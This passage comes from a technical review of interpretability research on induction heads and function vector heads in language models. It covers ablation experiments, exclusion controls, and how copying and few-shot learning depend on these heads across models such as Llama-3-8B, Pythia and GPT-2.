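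HAPAX also weakened copying but did not eliminate it. Copying accuracy was 86% below the standard model's after 5,000 steps, but 66% below it by the end of training. This recovery may have come from near-identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it, which let a model learn something close to copying without repeating an exact pair. In a stricter version, the researchers also excluded similar tokens, bringing the total excluded to 52.5%, and copying fell by 89%. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks dropped to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out of the examples. The tasks may depend partly on copying, or accuracy may have dropped because the model lost more than half of its training signal. The researchers did not train a model with 52.5% of positions excluded at random, which could have helped separate these explanations.

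Accuracy was low throughout, especially in translation, so the comparison may not carry over to tasks that only more capable models can do. The main results come from one seed. The two additional seeds, run on different hardware, gave similar patterns. So did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, in which HAPAX averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks and the standard model averaged 23.0%.

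Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse. They added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, keeping the amount of computation fixed. Induction heads emerged in earlier layers in the two smaller sizes, but few-shot accuracy did not reliably improve. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple word and letter tasks.

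## Removing heads from larger language models

Later researchers made knock-outs computationally feasible in large models by scoring the heads first and removing only the top-ranked ones, all at once. Removing them together also makes it harder for one induction head to compensate for the loss of another.

### Induction heads and pattern recognition

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked heads by prefix matching alone and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 in InternLM2-20B. They used mean ablation, which replaces each removed head's output with its average on ordinary English text rather than with zeros. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the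 same layers.

The prompts contained examples labelled "Foo" or "Bar", followed by a new case to label. In one task, "Foo" marked letters that repeat in pairs, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" marked random letters. In another, the label depended on whether two words named a fruit and an animal or a piece of furniture and a profession. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%.

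| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell more on a version of the word task with four labels and 20 examples, from 77.3% to 41.3% without the top 3% of induction heads, and to 73.1% without random ones. The researchers also tried standard language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to classify sentences as subjective or objective, removing 1% of heads cut this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Hate-speech detection was an exception,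 with no such gap.

In a further experiment, the heads stayed in place but could not attend to the tokens that induction would select. On the letter task, blocking this attention in 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3%. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 61.2%, which is worse than removing those heads altogether.

All of these are classification tasks in which the correct label appears among the examples, so a head that finds the right example can copy the answer. Crosbie and Shutova also pointed out that removing one mechanism cannot show that it is the only one that matters.

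### Function vector heads

The heads described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* appear to carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate. For instance, adding the representation of "give the opposite" to a model's internal state can make it produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for this ability in three steps:

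1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "Greece" might appear with "Beijing".
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.

The function vector score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

score = P(correct answer, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, head's output unchanged).

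They averaged this over prompts and tasks and called the top 2% of heads in each model function vector heads. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 other tasks to test the effect of removing them.

Induction heads and function vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads. But the scores were correlated, and in most models function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score.

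### The exclusion control

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation and compared the results with those from removing random heads. They first chose the highest-ranked induction heads and the highest-ranked function vector heads. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function vector heads lowered it even more, especially in larger models. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing the two kinds converged, possibly because the two groups increasingly contained the same heads.

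They then added a control called exclusion. When removing induction heads, they spared the top 2% of heads by function vector score and removed the next heads in the induction ranking instead. When removing function vector heads, they spared the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it substantially. The gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the effects were similar.

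Yin and Steinhardt concluded that earlier researchers had credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that also carry function vectors. This could explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, but Crosbie and Shutova did not compute function vector scores, and their tasks were unusually well suited to copying labels.

The exclusion results show that large models can do most few-shot tasks without the heads that rank high on induction but not on function vectors. Few-shot learning may still use induction, because a head could both find relevant examples by matching and pass on a code for the task. If such a head is in the top 2% for function vectors, the researchers leave it in place when they remove induction heads, so the experiment does not detect any contribution it makes through induction.

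The opposite run protects fewer mixed heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the 90th to 95th percentile for induction covers roughly ranks 50 to 100, but exclusion spares only the top 20. Most function vector heads can therefore still be removed despite their fairly high induction scores. Although the rule is the same in both directions, it attributes most of the effect of mixed heads to function vector heads.

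Prefix matching measures where a head attends in random text, while the function vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks. Ranking heads by function vector score should therefore be better at finding the heads that matter for few-shot accuracy, even though scoring and testing use separate tasks.

Disabling the induction behaviour inside a mixed head would be a more direct test. Crosbie and Shutova's attention-blocking experiment comes close, but it stopped heads from attending to the labels of earlier examples, and function vector heads may also need to attend to them. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function vector heads in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The heads that supported the correct answer directed 34–52% of their attention to the labels of earlier examples.

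Wang also found that removing heads as a group can hide large effects. Each prompt gave the models four pairs of numbers labelled A or B, and the models had to label a fifth pair by the same hidden rule. Some candidate heads supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the supportive heads reduced the correct label's advantage over the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressive heads increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups had almost no net effect. If induction heads also include opposing groups, they could affect the model's answers even when removing them all does no more harm than removing random heads.

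### Heads that change roles

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training in the seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually.

Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that made the opposite change. They suggested that induction might help heads learn the more complex function vector mechanism. The heads might also implement both mechanisms throughout, with induction becoming harder to detect as their attention patterns diversify. The researchers considered this less likely because removing function vector heads with low induction scores also hurt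 few-shot accuracy.

Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so the stepping-stone account cannot explain all of them. Şahin and colleagues' HAPAX model also learned abstractive tasks with much weaker induction heads, which suggests that strong induction is not a necessary first step.

### The in-context learning score in small models

Yin and Steinhardt used the same exclusion control when they measured the in-context learning score on 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function vector heads, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Like the HAPAX experiment, this result supports the 2022 claim about the score in larger models.

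The result for the smallest models is harder to reconcile with that experiment. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head did not affect the score significantly more than removing random heads did. Olsson and colleagues had found clear effects in even smaller models with MLP layers.

One likely reason is the comparison with random heads. In 2022, the researchers froze the attention patterns, so removing an ordinary head could not change where an induction head attended. Yin and Steinhardt don't describe freezing them. If the patterns aren't frozen, removing a random set of heads that includes a previous-token head can disable the remaining induction heads, which makes the random control more damaging. Leaving the patterns unfrozen also lets later heads compensate for missing induction heads.

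Exclusion is also crude in a small model. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head. Function vector scores were very low in this model, so the protected head may not really be a function vector head and could be one of the main induction heads. Training length may matter too. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and the small 2022 models on 10 billion, so the Pythia models had more time to develop other ways of using context.

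Pythia-70M has an induction head that matters for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that setting the output of the model's strongest induction head to zero lowered a score for completing copied sequences by 1.41. Removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16, so the head was not solely responsible. Yin and Steinhardt therefore probably found no clear effect because of their measure or method, rather than because the model lacks working induction heads.

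### Copying depends on more than the strongest heads

Researchers have also removed induction heads together and tested the models on repeated patterns. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In the simpler of their two main tasks, they put eight random tokens into four different orders and repeated each order eight times, mixing the orders at random. A token could have a different successor in each order, so attending equally to all its earlier successors would not be enough to predict the next token. As the sequence went on, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the correct order.

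When Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models' accuracy fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads did little damage to any model. The largest model may have had induction heads that the selection missed, or it may have used other heads. The researchers did find some non-induction heads that attended to the right places.

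They also removed one previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it could no longer reliably pick those from the correct order. The previous-token head was evidently passing on information about the wider context as well as the identity of the preceding token.

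*The Communication Map of a Transformer* gives a clearer picture of how many heads contribute to copying. It uses the weights to estimate how strongly each head's output can influence later heads, then sorts the heads into groups with strong connections. The test text is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the measure is

copying gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block.

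In GPT-2 Small, the five strongest induction heads belong to a group of 30. Replacing the outputs of those five with their averages eliminated 60.8% of the copying gain, compared with 0.5% for matched random heads. Removing all 30 eliminated 94.7%. Removing the other 25 while keeping the five induction heads eliminated 72.9%. Of those 25, removing only the main previous-token head eliminated 1.9%, and removing only the remaining 24 eliminated 13.5%.

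The same procedure gave very different results for the top five heads in other models. The last column shows the effect of removing as many random heads from outside the group as there are heads in the whole group.

| Model | Heads in group | Top five removed | Whole group removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
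| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means the model predicted the second block worse than the first. In a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads eliminated 63.5% of the gain, so its results provide little evidence about induction heads in particular.

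In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, removing only the top five heads has little effect on copying. The results from removing larger groups show that the remaining heads can compensate. However, these groups also contain heads that supply information to induction heads, and perhaps some with unrelated functions. In GPT-2 Large, removing the group raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which is severe general damage. The near-total loss of copying therefore cannot be attributed to induction heads alone.

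GPT-2 Small is also one of the models in which Yin and Steinhardt found no clear effect on the in-context learning score. Removing its top five induction heads eliminated most of its ability to copy random tokens but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats. An effect that small may be hard to distinguish from that of removing random heads, which would help explain their result.

### Architecture and position in the text

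Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the exclusion experiment on models that gain depth in different ways. The main comparison used three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was a conventional 36-layer model with about 3 billion parameters. The second was a "grown" model, which the researchers expanded from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers and training the copies further. The third was a "looped" model with 28 distinct layers, eight of which it runs twice, for 36 layers of computation in total.

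The researchers used mean ablation to remove 1–20% of heads. They measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks by how closely the words in the model's answers matched the correct ones. In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the in-context learning score more. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the conventional one.

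Growth probably increases this reliance by copying induction heads that have already formed. Kapl and colleagues traced the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads to four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the 12 descended from the two that already had high prefix-matching scores before the first duplication.

They also measured how the increase in loss varied with position in texts of 4,096 tokens when they removed 9% of heads. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads initially raised the loss more than removing induction heads, but this effect then largely levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models, but not in the conventional model. Since the in-context learning score stops at token 500, it misses much of what induction heads contribute to predictions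 in longer texts. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences between architectures could be due to chance, but the effect of removing induction heads grew with position in all three.
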